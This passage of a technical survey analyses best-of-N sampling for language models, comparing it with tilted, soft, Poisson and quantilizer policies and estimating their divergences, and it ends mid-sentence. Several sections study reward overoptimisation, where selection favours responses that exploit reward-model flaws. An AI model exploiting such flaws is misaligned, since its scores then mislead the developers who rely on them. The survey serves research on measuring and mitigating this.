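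Both theorems show only that the KL per token approaches zero. The KL of the whole response can keep growing, and the TV can approach 1. Suppose a response is 1,000 fair coin flips and the reward is the number of heads. If the tilted policy's coins land heads 60% of the time, its KL from the base is 20.1, so N in the theorem is e^20.1, about 560 million.

Best-of-N then returns between 590 and 599 heads about 90% of the time. The tilted policy averages 600 heads with a standard deviation of 15, so it often returns counts as far from the average as 580 or 620. If the system breaks ties at random, the KL between the two policies is about 1.2, or 0.0012 per flip, yet the TV is about two thirds. As the sequence length m increases, the spread of the tilted policy's reward grows in proportion to √m while best-of-N's reward stays in a narrow band, so the TV tends to 1.

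No other selection rule could match this target with 560 million draws either. The hockey-stick divergence at that N is about 0.44, which is the lowest TV any rule could achieve.

Yang and colleagues also ran experiments with randomly generated base distributions and rewards. With more than 1,000 possible outputs, the KL divergence between best-of-N and the tilted policy stayed below 0.01 for every N up to 1,000. With fewer than ten outputs, it stayed below 0.5. They adjusted the tilted policy to each N, so these figures do not show convergence to a fixed target.

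Mroueh gives a bound for finite N. If rewards lie between −B and B, and the tilted policy has a KL of Δ = log N from the base, then

KL(π_N ‖ π*) ≤ √(2π) × (B/λ) × (e^(2B/λ) − 1) × e^(−Δ/2).

The last factor shrinks as N grows, but λ must also fall for the tilted policy's KL to grow with N. A tilted policy's KL from the base is at most 2B/λ, so e^(2B/λ) is at least e^Δ = N, and the overall bound increases with N. At N = 16 the bound is never below 13 nats, although best-of-16 is at most 1.8 nats from the base. The bound is therefore too large to be useful for judging how closely best-of-N matches the tilted policy.

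Sriraman and Block prove that best-of-N with a well-chosen N achieves the best possible guarantee on win rate relative to a comparison policy, if the reward model ranks typical pairs of responses accurately. A system can meet this guarantee without imitating the comparison policy, and it may even win more often by departing from it.

### Soft best-of-N

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* avoids the overshoot by choosing one of the N candidates at random, with probability proportional to exp(r(y)/λ). With N = 1, this is the base policy. It converges to ordinary best-of-N as λ tends to zero with N fixed, and to the tilted policy at a given λ as N grows with that λ fixed.

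The sampler's output distribution converges to the tilted policy as N grows because the average weight of the N candidates approaches Z, the tilted policy's normalizing constant. The sampler in effect uses this average as its estimate of Z. When N is small, a high-scoring candidate's own weight inflates the estimate, so the sampler returns such candidates less often than the tilted policy would.

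The size of this error follows from an exact formula. If w(y) is the weight of y and W is the total weight of the other N − 1 candidates, the sampler returns y with probability

π_ref(y) w(y) × E[N/(w(y) + W)].

Since 1/t is a convex function of t, Jensen's inequality shows that this probability is at least π*(y) × N/(N − 1 + x(y)). Taking logarithms, averaging over the target and using Jensen's inequality again gives

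KL(π* ‖ π_soft) ≤ log(1 + χ²(π* ‖ π_ref)/N).

The paper writes χ² in an equivalent form, as the squared coefficient of variation of the weights. For rewards between 0 and 1, the KL is at most sinh²(1/(2λ))/N. With this bound, guaranteeing a KL of at most 0.01 takes 28 draws at λ = 1 but about 550,000 at λ = 0.1.

The first inequality also gives a TV bound in terms of chi-squared:

TV(π_soft, π*) ≤ (χ²(π* ‖ π_ref) + TV(π*, π_ref))/N.

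Soft best-of-N therefore needs at most about χ²/ε draws when χ² is not small. This matches Block and Polyanskiy's rate without a logarithmic factor, and the method doesn't require knowing the highest possible reward.

Expanding the exact formula for large N gives a TV of approximately E_π*[|x − 1 − χ²|]/(2N). For two equally likely responses scored 0 and 1, with λ = 1, this is about 0.182/N.

The paper's conflicting lower bound of order 1/√N depends on a faulty step that replaces 1/(1 − δ + c), which is greater than 1 for large N, with the smaller quantity 1 − δ/2. The paper also claims that the KL cannot fall faster than 1/N, but in the two-response example it drops from 0.0066 at N = 4 to 0.0015 at N = 8, less than a quarter of its earlier value.

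The next table gives the TV from the tilted policy at λ = 1 in the three-response example. Rejection sampling uses the correct maximum ratio of 2.77 and returns a random candidate if it accepts none.

| N | Best-of-N | Soft best-of-N | Rejection sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.188 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 2 | 0.109 | 0.126 | 0.120 |
| 3 | 0.091 | 0.097 | 0.077 |
| 4 | 0.104 | 0.078 | 0.049 |
| 8 | 0.293 | 0.043 | 0.008 |
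| Limit | 0.723 | 0 | 0 |

At N = 2, best-of-N is closer to the target than soft best-of-N or rejection sampling, so it is a reasonable choice for a developer limited to two draws. From N = 3 on, rejection sampling has the smallest error, which shrinks geometrically. It gets within 0.01 of the target at N = 8, while soft best-of-N needs about 37 draws. But rejection sampling needs a value for the highest possible reward. If the developer sets this to 4 instead of 2, the TV at N = 8 is 0.132, about three times that of soft best-of-N.

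Long responses are hard for both methods. When tokens are independent and the reward is a sum over tokens, 1 + χ² for the whole response is the product of its values for the individual tokens. In the coin example, it is 1.04 for one flip and about 10¹⁷ for 1,000 flips.

The paper uses a similar model to argue for selecting smaller pieces of a sequence at a time. Soft best-of-N applied to each flip separately could keep the whole sequence within 0.01 of the target with about 14,000 candidates per flip. In a real system, this would require the reward model to score unfinished text at every step, but most reward models score only complete responses.

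### Best-of-Poisson

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) presents *Best-of-Poisson*, a version of best-of-N in which the number of candidates is random. The method draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds 1 so that there is always a candidate, samples that many candidates, and returns the one with the highest score. On average, it samples μ + 1 candidates.

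Suppose the reward is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 under the base policy. For a response with reward u, the density ratio of Best-of-Poisson to the base policy is then (μu + 1)e^(μ(u−1)). The factor e^(μu) has the same form as the weight in a tilted policy, and μu + 1 changes more slowly, so Best-of-Poisson is similar to a tilted policy. The ratio for Best-of-N is N u^(N−1), which is almost zero for low-scoring responses. Best-of-Poisson returns them more often because it sometimes draws only one or two candidates.

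Khalaf and colleagues compare Best-of-Poisson with the tilted policy that has the same expected reward. They report that the two policies' KLs from the base differ by at most 0.007. Because the expected rewards are equal, this difference is also the KL from Best-of-Poisson to the tilted policy. At μ = 3, or four draws on average, direct calculation gives a KL of 0.0007, compared with 0.019 from best-of-4 to its matching tilted policy. By Pinsker's inequality, Best-of-Poisson's TV from the tilted policy at μ = 3 is at most 0.018.

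The close match depends on the reward being uniform. Khalaf and colleagues point out that almost any reward becomes roughly uniform when replaced with its rank. However, this changes the target from the policy tilted by the raw reward to one tilted by rank.

Best-of-Poisson depends only on the order of the scores, so it also overshoots a fixed target as μ grows. In the three-response example, its smallest TV from the tilted policy is 0.047, at μ = 2.19. That is about half the smallest TV best-of-N can reach, with a similar average number of draws. Soft best-of-N and rejection sampling can reach a lower TV by drawing more.

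## What happens when the reward used for selection is inaccurate

A sampler can match its target almost perfectly and still give poor answers if the target is based on an inaccurate reward. Best-of-N selects by a proxy reward, so the average proxy score never falls as N rises. The true reward can fall, depending mainly on the proxy's errors among high-scoring responses. Researchers call such a fall *overoptimisation* or *reward hacking*.

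### How the proxy can rise while the true reward falls

Random error alone does not always cause overoptimisation. Error usually inflates the score of the highest-scoring candidate, which Khalaf and colleagues compare to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. But if the true rewards and errors are independent and normally distributed, the true reward still rises with N.

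For the true reward to fall, the errors have to get worse towards the top of the ranking. Suppose proxy scores are uniform between 0 and 1 under the base policy. The true reward equals the proxy score, except that the top 5% of responses exploit a flaw in the reward model and are worth 0. The average true reward of best-of-N is then

∫₀^0.95 u × N u^(N−1) du = (N/(N+1)) × 0.95^(N+1).

| N | Average proxy score | Chance of a flawed winner | Average true reward | TV from the base |
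|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 5.0% | 0.451 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 18.5% | 0.619 | 0.472 |
| 16 | 0.941 | 56.0% | 0.394 | 0.779 |
| 64 | 0.985 | 96.2% | 0.035 | 0.921 |

The first few extra samples help because they replace poor responses with better ones. Later samples mostly raise the chance that the candidates include a flawed response, which best-of-N then always selects. If a fraction f of responses is flawed, the true reward peaks near N = 1/√f, which is about 4 here and about 100 when f is one in 10,000. An ordinary evaluation of the base policy could easily miss a flaw that rare.

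### Overoptimisation curves

The best-known measurements of this pattern come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They labelled pairs of responses with it and trained smaller proxy models on those labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, by best-of-N or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score.

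Writing d for the square root of the KL from the base policy, they fitted the gain in gold score with two formulas:

- best-of-N: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy's size. Larger proxies allowed more improvement before the decline. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that d, which is four times the KL of its peak. The reinforcement learning curve returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL of its peak. Mroueh notes that the study treated the KL formula for best-of-N as exact.

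Reinforcement learning needed a far larger KL than best-of-N, both to improve the gold score and to overoptimise. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL is a poor measure for comparing the amount of optimisation between methods. Changes that don't affect the reward can still increase KL. For example, if a response contains 20 independent choices between two equally likely and equally good phrasings, always making the same choices adds 20 × log 2 ≈ 13.9 nats without improving the reward. Best-of-4 has a KL of at most 0.636 nats and, without ties, beats a single sample from the original policy 80% of the time on the reward used for selection.

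Later experiments produced similar curves with other models, but not in every case. Khalaf and colleagues trained proxies with 44 million parameters on between 10,000 and 80,000 labelled pairs, some with a quarter of the labels flipped, and scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. In some runs the true reward rose and then fell, while in others the proxy was so poor that the base policy was the best choice. Huang and colleagues found that best-of-N's accuracy kept improving as N grew with some pairings of policy and reward model. Eisenstein and colleagues tried ensembles of reward models as a remedy and reported in the title of their 2023 paper that these "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

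### If the proxy is never far wrong

Mroueh considers a proxy that is within ε_max of the true reward on every response. The error then has a range of at most 2ε_max, and applying the TV bound on expected reward to the error gives

|true gain − proxy gain| ≤ 2ε_max × TV(π_N, π_ref).

Mroueh uses one side of this inequality to limit how much true reward best-of-N can gain. The gain is at most the sub-Gaussian bound for the proxy, √(2σ²(log N − (N − 1)/N)), plus 2ε_max × TV. The other side shows that the true gain is at least the proxy gain minus 2ε_max × TV, which limits the harm. With uniform proxy scores and ε_max = 0.1, best-of-16 raises the average proxy score by 0.441, so the true reward rises by at least 0.441 − 0.2 × 0.779 = 0.285.

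TV never exceeds 1, so the true gain stays within 2ε_max of the proxy gain however large N becomes. A small ε_max therefore rules out a severe collapse. In the table above, ε_max is 1, so the bound does not rule out any outcome.

A small ε_max is unrealistic because developers train reward models on a limited number of mostly typical responses. A response with a base probability of one in a billion will almost certainly not be in the training data, so the data does not limit the reward model's error on it. As N grows, best-of-N selects more often from the rare responses that the training data covers worst.

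The workshop version of *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, a paper later presented at the ICLR 2026 conference, also relies on the largest error. It bounds best-of-N's regret against the best possible policy by

ε_max(√C₁ + √C₂) + 2R√(½ log(1 + (C₁ − 1)/N)),

where R is the maximum reward, and C₁ and C₂ are one divided by the base probability of the top responses under the proxy and under the true reward. This bound doesn't grow with N, but C₁ and C₂ can be enormous. If both probabilities are one in a billion, the error term is about 63,000 × ε_max.

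A direct argument gives a much tighter bound on regret for large N. Once best-of-N almost always returns the response with the highest proxy reward, its regret is at most about 2ε_max, because the proxy can overestimate the reward of that response by at most ε_max and underestimate the reward of the truly best response by at most ε_max.

The paper mainly studies soft best-of-N. At temperature λ, the sampler's KL divergence from the base policy is at most log(N/(1 + (N − 1)e^(−R/λ))), which never exceeds R/λ. Its regret bound replaces the largest error with an average that gives more weight to large errors, and adds a term λ log C₂. A moderate temperature can therefore give a smaller regret bound than best-of-N when the worst errors are much larger than typical ones.

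In an experiment with a 1-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model and prompts designed to elicit harmful responses, a language model judged the true quality of the answers. With a weak reward model, performance fell at large N, and soft selection reduced this drop.

### When the error is small only on average

Huang and colleagues make a weaker assumption about the proxy. Let ε² be its average squared error over base-policy responses, R the maximum reward, and C = 1 + χ²(π* ‖ π_ref) the coverage of a comparison policy π*. For large enough N, best-of-N's regret against π* is at most a constant times

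R C log(R/ε)/N + √(N ε²).

The first term comes from having too few good candidates. With N draws, some selection rule can imitate π* except on responses whose density ratio exceeds roughly N, and by Markov's inequality those responses have probability at most about C/N. Best-of-N's choice scores at least as high on the proxy as any other rule's choice from the same candidates.

The second term is the loss caused by the proxy's errors. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average reward-model error under best-of-N is at most √((1 + χ²(π_N ‖ π_ref)) ε²). The factor 1 + χ² is at most N²/(2N − 1), which is never more than N.

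Raising N shrinks the first term and increases the second. They balance, up to constants, at

N ≈ (R C log(R/ε)/ε)^(2/3), with regret ≈ (R C ε² log(R/ε))^(1/3).

When C is at least 16, no method that works by drawing and scoring responses can guarantee a regret below ¼√(C ε²). For R = 1, C = 27 and ε = 0.001, ignoring constants and logarithms, the best N is 900 and best-of-N has a regret of 0.03, while √(C ε²) is 0.005.

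A simple example shows why the second term is needed. Suppose all responses have the same true reward and proxy score, except for one with base probability 1/N. The proxy scores this response slightly above the others, but its true reward is h lower. The average squared error is about h²/N, so h can be as large as ε√N. Best-of-N returns the bad response whenever it is among the candidates, which happens at least 63% of the time. The loss is therefore about 0.63 × ε√N compared with a policy that never returns the bad response.

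Huang and colleagues prove that for every N there is a problem with good coverage on which best-of-N's regret is of order ε^(2/3), up to logarithms. Knowing C and ε is therefore not enough to choose an N with a better guarantee. But the hard problem can change with N, so a developer who tunes N on the actual task may still do better.

Best-of-N has a stronger guarantee if the density ratio of π* never exceeds some M. With N ≈ M log(R/ε), its regret is of order √(M ε² log(R/ε)), which is close to the lower limit when M is close to C. For example, M equals C on tasks with right-or-wrong answers if π* is the base policy restricted to correct answers, because every correct answer then has the same density ratio, one divided by the base accuracy.

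### A sampler with a chi-squared penalty

In best-of-N, the number of candidates also determines how strongly the method selects for high scores. Huang and colleagues separate the two in a method called *inference-time pessimism*. Its target policy maximises the expected proxy reward minus (β/2) × χ²(π ‖ π_ref), and has the density ratio

π(y)/π_ref(y) = max(0, (r̂(y) − c)/β),

where r̂ is the proxy reward and c is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The ratio rises in a straight line with the score, whereas the tilted policy's ratio rises exponentially.

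In the three-response example with β = 1, c is −0.2 and the ratios are 0.2, 1.2 and 2.2. The policy returns A, B and C with probabilities 0.06, 0.72 and 0.22. Its expected proxy reward is 1.16, the same as that of the tilted policy at λ = 1, but its chi-squared divergence is 0.36, compared with 0.43 for the tilted policy.

To sample from this policy, the system takes three steps.

1. Draw N responses and score them.
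2. Find the c at which the average of max(0, (r̂(y) − c)/β) over the candidates is 1.
3. Use rejection sampling with these density ratios, and return an ordinary base-policy draw if it accepts no candidate.

Increasing N brings the output closer to a fixed policy instead of strengthening the selection. For that fixed policy, the average error is at most √((1 + χ²)ε²), which in turn is at most (β/2)(1 + χ²) + ε²/(2β). The penalty in the objective already accounts for the part that contains χ². Comparing the policy with π* on the penalised objective then gives

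regret ≤ √(C ε²) + βC/2 + ε²/(2β).

At β = ε/√C, the right-hand side is 2√(C ε²), within a factor of eight of the lower limit. The method needs about R√C/ε samples, ignoring logarithmic factors. In the example above, that is 5,200 samples, compared with 900 for best-of-N at its best setting. Huang and colleagues point out that accuracy can still decline as N grows if a small N happens to beat the guarantee, but it won't fall below the guarantee.

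### Results on mathematics and science questions

Huang and colleagues compared the methods on GSM8K, on the harder MATH problems, and on college mathematics and chemistry questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test. They used four reward models, ranging in size from OASST, with 1.4 billion parameters, to ArmoRM, with 8 billion. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to the base policy when each method had 8,192 samples available.

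| Base policy and test | Method | OASST | Gemma-RM | Llama-RM | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini, GSM8K | Pessimism | +0.9 | +5.6 | +12.0 | +12.4 |
| | Best-of-8,192 | −5.6 | +4.1 | +12.1 | +13.1 |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | Pessimism | +4.2 | +25.4 | +57.3 | +53.2 |
| | Best-of-8,192 | −12.1 | +22.5 | +58.3 | +63.7 |
| Mistral-7B, MATH | Pessimism | +10.3 | +46.2 | +129.6 | +91.4 |
| | Best-of-8,192 | −20.1 | +47.5 | +133.1 | +102.1 |

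With OASST, best-of-8,192 made all three results worse than the base policy, while pessimism improved them slightly. With the two strongest reward models, best-of-8,192 did as well as pessimism or better. Its lead of 10.5 points for Mistral on GSM8K with ArmoRM is far larger than the standard errors of about 1.8 points. On MMLU, the differences were mostly within the margin of error.

The comparison favours pessimism, because the researchers used its best β but didn't tune N for best-of-N. They report that the two methods perform similarly when N is well chosen. They think this is because every answer in these tests is either right or wrong, and their theory predicts that best-of-N does well in that case. They expect a larger difference on tasks with finer grades of quality, such as judging a whole proof, but did not test this.

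### The same question with win rates

Sriraman and Block measure both performance and proxy error by comparisons. Their *pairwise error*, ε_pw, is the average disagreement between the proxy and the true reward about which of two base-policy responses is better. A reversed order counts as 1, and a tie under only one of the two rewards counts as ½. They bound best-of-N's shortfall in win rate against π* by a constant times

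N ε_pw log(1/ε_pw) + E_M(π* ‖ π_ref), with M = N/log(1/ε_pw).

One term grows with N and the other shrinks, as in the bound on expected reward. The first grows because best-of-N makes any response at most N times as likely, so it can multiply the rate of wrong comparisons by at most N. The hockey-stick divergence E_M measures how much of π* the candidates don't cover.

Sriraman and Block also prove that no method based on drawing and scoring samples can guarantee a shortfall below a constant times the smallest value of M ε_pw + E_M(π* ‖ π_ref) over all M. With a suitable N, best-of-N reaches this limit up to a logarithmic factor. If only χ² is known about π*, E_M is at most χ²/(4(M − 1)), so the limit is at most of order √(χ² ε_pw).

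An N that is too large still leads to overoptimisation. Sriraman and Block therefore propose a policy that maximises

E_π[r̂] − R × E_M(π ‖ π_ref).

The solution is to sample at random from the top 1/M of the base policy's responses, ranked by proxy score. Each unit of probability above the cap of M times the base probability adds at most R to the expected score, and the penalty subtracts R, so exceeding the cap never improves the objective. The best policy therefore gives the highest-scoring responses exactly M times their base probability until the total reaches 1.

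### Quantilizers

This policy is the *quantilizer* that Jessica Taylor proposed in *Quantilizers* (2016), which Sriraman and Block don't cite. Taylor considered an agent whose utility function might be badly wrong for some actions. A q-quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction q of a trusted base distribution, ranked by utility. For every nonnegative cost function, its expected cost is at most 1/q times the base distribution's. Among all policies with this guarantee, the quantilizer has the highest expected utility.

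The two optimisation problems have the same solution when q = 1/M. If a cost is 1 for one response and 0 for all others, Taylor's guarantee limits that response's density ratio to M. The same argument applies to every response, so the guarantee caps all the ratios at M. Conversely, any policy that meets this cap satisfies the guarantee for every cost. Taylor's quantilizer therefore maximises reward under a cap on the density ratio, while Sriraman and Block use a penalty large enough to enforce the same cap.

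If several responses tie at the cutoff, the quantilizer includes only part of their probability. In the three-response example with M = 4, the top quarter contains all of C's probability and a quarter of B's, so the quantilizer returns C with probability 0.4 and B with probability 0.6.

Without ties in reward, a quantilizer has the same distribution as rewind-and-repeat with a cutoff that one response in M reaches. Its divergences from the base policy are therefore log M for KL, 1 − 1/M for TV, and M − 1 for chi-squared.

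With a fixed number of draws, Sriraman and Block return a random response from the top N/M of the N candidates, rounded up. For N up to M, this is ordinary best-of-N. They bound the shortfall in win rate by a constant times

E_M(π* ‖ π_ref) + M ε_pw + 1/N,

so increasing N no longer weakens the guarantee. The developer still has to choose M.

The TV between this sampler and the exact quantilizer is approximately 0.4 × √((M − 1)/N) for large N, because the number of candidates above the true cutoff varies from batch to batch. With M = 2 and N = 100, it is about 0.04, which exceeds the paper's stated upper bound of 1/N = 0.01. The 1/N term in the win-rate bound is still correct, because the misplaced responses rank close to the cutoff.

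The earlier example with 5% flawed responses shows that two policies with the same KL can differ in true reward. Best-of-16 and a quantilizer with M = 6.27 both have a KL of 1.835, but the average true reward is 0.394 for best-of-16 and 0.615 for the quantilizer. The quantilizer returns a flawed response 31% of the time, compared with 56% for best-of-16, because it doesn't favour the top scores within its selected group. When each method uses its best setting, the average true reward is 0.688 for the quantilizer and 0.619 for best-of-N.

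### What the two analyses disagree about

Huang and colleagues find best-of-N suboptimal, while Sriraman and Block find it optimal up to a logarithmic factor. Both can be right because they use different objectives and measures of error.

When all rewards are 0 or 1, the two analyses agree. A policy's win rate against the base is then ½ plus half its gain in expected reward, so a shortfall in win rate is half the shortfall in expected reward. The pairwise error is at most ε², and the two rates, √(χ² ε_pw) and √(C ε²), have the same form.

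They differ when rewards can take many values. A limit on average squared error allows large errors on rare responses, as in the trap, where the possible loss grows like √N. Under the pairwise measure, each wrong comparison counts at most 1, however large the difference in quality. The trap reverses the order in about 2/N of all comparisons, even if h is tiny. With a tiny h, best-of-N's win rate would fall sharply although users would lose almost nothing in expected reward.

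A small value of one error measure does not guarantee a small value of the other. Multiplying all proxy scores by 10 leaves the pairwise error unchanged but can greatly increase the squared error. If many responses have almost the same true reward, tiny proxy errors can change their order, making the pairwise error large while the squared error stays near zero. Sriraman and Block show that a small pairwise error does not guarantee a small loss of expected reward. They also construct problems where the chi-squared sampler's shortfall in win rate, even with the best β, is larger than the quantilizer's by an arbitrarily large factor.

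The choice of objective should depend on what matters in the application. Win rate suits tasks where the only data are comparisons, but it doesn't reflect how much worse some mistakes are than others. Disastrous answers in 1% of cases lower the win rate by at most one percentage point, and slightly inferior answers in the same cases could lower it by just as much.

The guarantee also depends on which model the policy is compared against. If a benchmark measures wins against another model whose density ratio relative to the base policy is at most L, the error term in the best-of-N bound becomes L times as large.

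### Choosing the setting from data

A developer rarely knows coverage or proxy error well enough to calculate the best N. *HedgeTune*, an algorithm by Khalaf and colleagues, estimates it from a set of responses with both proxy and true scores. The true scores could come from a reward model too expensive to use on every candidate. HedgeTune replaces proxy scores with their ranks u and looks for the N at which the average true reward stops changing:

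∫₀¹ r*(u) (1 + N log u) u^(N−1) du = 0,

where r*(u) is the average true reward at rank u. In the example with 5% flawed responses, the solution is 3.9, which rounds to the correct answer of 4. The authors derive similar equations for the temperature of soft best-of-N and the mean of Best-of-Poisson.

HedgeTune relies on a theorem that the average true reward either moves in one direction as N grows or has a single turning point. The theorem is stated for every bounded true reward, but it is false for some of them. For example, if the true reward r*(u) is 1 for ranks u between 0.5 and 0.9 and above 0.999, and 0 elsewhere, its average under best-of-N is 0.401 at N = 1, 0.607 at N = 3, 0.095 at N = 100 and almost 1 at N = 10,000. The conclusion holds if r*(u) has at most one turning point. Otherwise a developer should check the whole range of N, since the first solution may not be the best.

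Khalaf and colleagues tested the method on 60,000 responses to one summarisation prompt, using a proxy reward that they made misleading only for the highest-ranking responses. When the proxy was wrong on the top 5%, soft best-of-N with a tuned temperature achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N once N reached roughly 50. The benefit depends on having enough true scores for high-ranking responses, which are rare in an ordinary sample.

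Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, adjust the selection for each prompt without using true scores. They argue that strong selection is worthwhile when very high proxy scores are rare, and that caution is better when many responses score near the maximum. They call the second case heavy-tailed, but the scores are bounded, so the term has a different meaning from the one in Kwa and colleagues' theorem. The method estimates the shape of the upper tail from the candidates' scores and uses it to choose a penalty from the Tsallis family of divergences, ranging from KL to chi-squared.

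Apart from a normalising shift, this penalty replaces the tilted policy's weight exp(r̂/λ) with

(1 + (α − 1) r̂/λ)^(1/(α−1)).

The weight approaches the exponential as α tends to 1 and is linear at α = 2. With λ = 0.1 and α = 1.5, a response scored 1 has 36 times the weight of a response scored 0, much closer to the linear rule than to the exponential one. Hsu and colleagues report better results than fixed strategies on mathematics, multiple-choice and human-preference tests, across a range of base policies and reward models.

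A developer cannot tell from the shape of the score distribution whether the high scores are correct. In the example with 5% flawed responses, the proxy scores are uniform, as they would be if the proxy were perfect. Best-of-Tails would therefore treat the two cases alike, although the best N is about 4 with the flawed proxy and as large as possible with the perfect one. The method can work well when tail shape is correlated with proxy error, as it may be for some reward models, but a developer needs some true scores to check this.

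## Estimating the distances from real model outputs

When no two draws tie, the distances between best-of-N and the base policy depend only on N. A developer has to estimate them when scores tie or responses repeat, and almost always when comparing best-of-N with a policy other than the base. How well the estimation works depends on whether the developer can see scores, the probabilities a model gives its responses, or only text.

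### Using scores alone

A developer can estimate a response's reward rank U by drawing M responses from the base policy and finding the fraction that score no higher. The response's estimated density ratio is then N U^(N−1). The estimated rank has a standard error of √(U(1 − U)/M), and raising the rank to the power N−1 magnifies the error. With 250 samples and a true rank of 0.9, the standard error is 0.019. An error of that size changes the estimated ratio by about a third when N = 16 and by a factor of about eight when N = 100. Sessa and colleagues give this sensitivity as one reason to avoid a large N when training a model to imitate best-of-N.

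*Variational Best-of-N Alignment* reports that a test for equality found no significant difference between score distributions estimated from 250 and from 600 samples on any of the 5,000 prompts. With these sample sizes, the test detects only gaps in rank of about 0.1 or more, which is too coarse when N is large.

A developer can also use the scores to estimate how often best-of-N shows some behaviour, without generating N new responses for every observation. If the M base responses are sorted by score and there are no ties, the i-th lowest has the highest score in C(i − 1, N − 1) of the C(M, N) possible batches of N, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Weighting each response by this share gives an unbiased estimate of the behaviour's rate under best-of-N. For a behaviour unrelated to the score, the estimate from 1,000 base responses is about as precise as one from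 120 independent best-of-16 winners. Splitting the same responses into separate batches of 16 would give only 62 winners.

When scores tie and the system picks at random among the tied candidates, all responses with the same score have the same density ratio, so the distance between the base and best-of-N policies equals the distance between their score distributions. If a checker accepts 100 of 1,000 base responses, the estimated accuracy is 10% for the base policy and 1 − 0.9^16 = 81.5% for best-of-16. The estimated TV is therefore 0.715 and the estimated KL is 1.416, compared with 0.779 and 1.835 from the formulas for untied scores. Sampling error in the base accuracy gives the TV a 95% range of about 0.66 to 0.75.

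This works poorly when scores take many values. A response that appears once in 1,000 samples may have a probability of one in 500 or one in a trillion, and we can't tell which from its score.

### Using the base model's probabilities

The base model's own probabilities show how rare a response is. Beirami and colleagues use them to estimate best-of-N's KL from the base policy. Run best-of-N once, and let ε be the base probability of the winner. The estimate is

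(1 − ε)^N × [log N + (N − 1) log(1 − ε) − (N − 1)/N] + (1 − (1 − ε)^N) × log((1 − (1 − ε)^N)/ε).

This estimate treats the winner as the highest-scoring response the base policy can write, and every other response as too rare to appear twice. A batch contains the winner with probability 1 − (1 − ε)^N. The second term comes from this probability and the winner's density ratio, which is the same probability divided by ε. The first term covers batches without the winner. The estimate reduces to the formula log N − (N − 1)/N when ε is far below 1/N. When ε is far above 1/N, it is close to log(1/ε), the KL of a policy that always returns the winner.

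In the three-response example with N = 4, the estimate is 0.602 if A wins, 0.418 if B wins and 0.635 if C wins. Its average is 0.494, while the true KL is 0.445 and the formula gives 0.636.

Beirami and colleagues prove that every estimate lies between 0 and the formula's value. They conjecture that the average estimate never falls below the true KL. They have no proof of this, but tens of thousands of randomly generated examples are consistent with it. They also prove that the expression is an upper bound on the true KL if ε is the probability of the best possible response, but a developer usually doesn't know that probability.

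They also state that a number of runs proportional to log N × log(1/δ) brings the standard deviation of the average estimate below δ. That is too few runs, because averaging M independent estimates divides the standard deviation only by √M. For best-of-16, each estimate lies between 0 and 1.835, so its standard deviation is at most 0.92, and about 340 runs are enough to guarantee that the average has a standard deviation of at most 0.05. The estimate varies most on prompts where a rare, excellent response appears in some batches but not in others.

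In the Gemma experiment, Beirami and colleagues used four prompts from the Alpaca instruction dataset. They used the response's log-probability as the reward in one run and rewarded short responses in another. The formula is too high for prompts whose answers vary little. On these prompts, the estimate was very close to the proven upper bound, which they calculated using the best response's probability, estimated from 100 samples. A prompt such as "Give three tips for staying healthy" allows many answers, so each full response has a tiny probability and the estimate nearly equals the formula. At a log-probability of −100, the two are indistinguishable for any practical N.

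The estimator does not account for tied scores between different texts. For the checker with 10% base accuracy and random tie-breaking, the true KL never exceeds 2.303, but the estimate at N = 1,000 is 5.909 if every text is rare. The score distribution gives a better estimate in this case.

Rewind-and-repeat, which draws responses until one reaches a fixed score, has a simpler estimator that needs no probabilities. If the method stops at draw m, the estimate is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(m − 1), or 0 if m = 1. For example, stopping at the fourth draw gives 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 ≈ 1.83. Beirami and colleagues prove that this estimator is unbiased.

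### When both policies' probabilities are available

If a developer can compute the probabilities of responses under both P and Q, total variation is surprisingly easy to estimate. It equals

TV(P, Q) = E_P[max(0, 1 − Q(y)/P(y))],

so the developer can draw responses from P and average the expression in brackets. Each value lies between 0 and 1, so the standard error from 1,000 samples is at most 0.016, however many responses are possible.

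KL is an average of log ratios, which are unbounded. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) compares several ways to estimate it. The basic method samples responses from one model and averages the log ratio of their probabilities under the two models. The paper's improved method uses the same samples, but computes the exact KL between the two models' next-token distributions at each position and adds up the values. The resulting estimate is unbiased, never negative, and never more variable than the basic one.

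They tested the methods on a GPT-2 model before and after fine-tuning to write positive film reviews, with 4,000 samples for each of 512 prompts. The basic method and theirs both gave a KL of 6.76, with standard deviations of 0.16 and 0.11 respectively. A third method, common in training software, adds Q(y)/P(y) − 1 to each log ratio. This term averages zero in theory, but its variance is the chi-squared divergence of Q from P. This method gave a KL of 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54.

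The gap of 0.48 means the sampled ratios averaged about 0.52 instead of 1. Amini and colleagues attribute the error to numerical instability. Missing samples could also cause it, because the fine-tuned model almost never writes negative reviews, which had much of the original model's probability.

Estimates of chi-squared itself are even more sensitive to missing samples. The earlier target asks a clarifying question in 2% of responses, while the base policy does so in one of every 100,000. The density ratio of those responses is 2,000, and chi-squared is about 40. A set of 1,000 base samples has a 99% chance of containing no clarifying question, in which case the estimate is 0.0004. If one does appear, the estimate jumps to about 4,000. Sampling from the target would solve the problem, though a developer who could do that would not need to imitate it. The ratio's average under the target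 is 1 + χ², so a thousand target samples would give an estimate of about 40 with a standard error of 9.

### Distance to a tilted policy

For the tilted policy, the developer knows the reward but not the constant Z. By the identity behind the tilted policy, the KL from best-of-N to the target has three parts:

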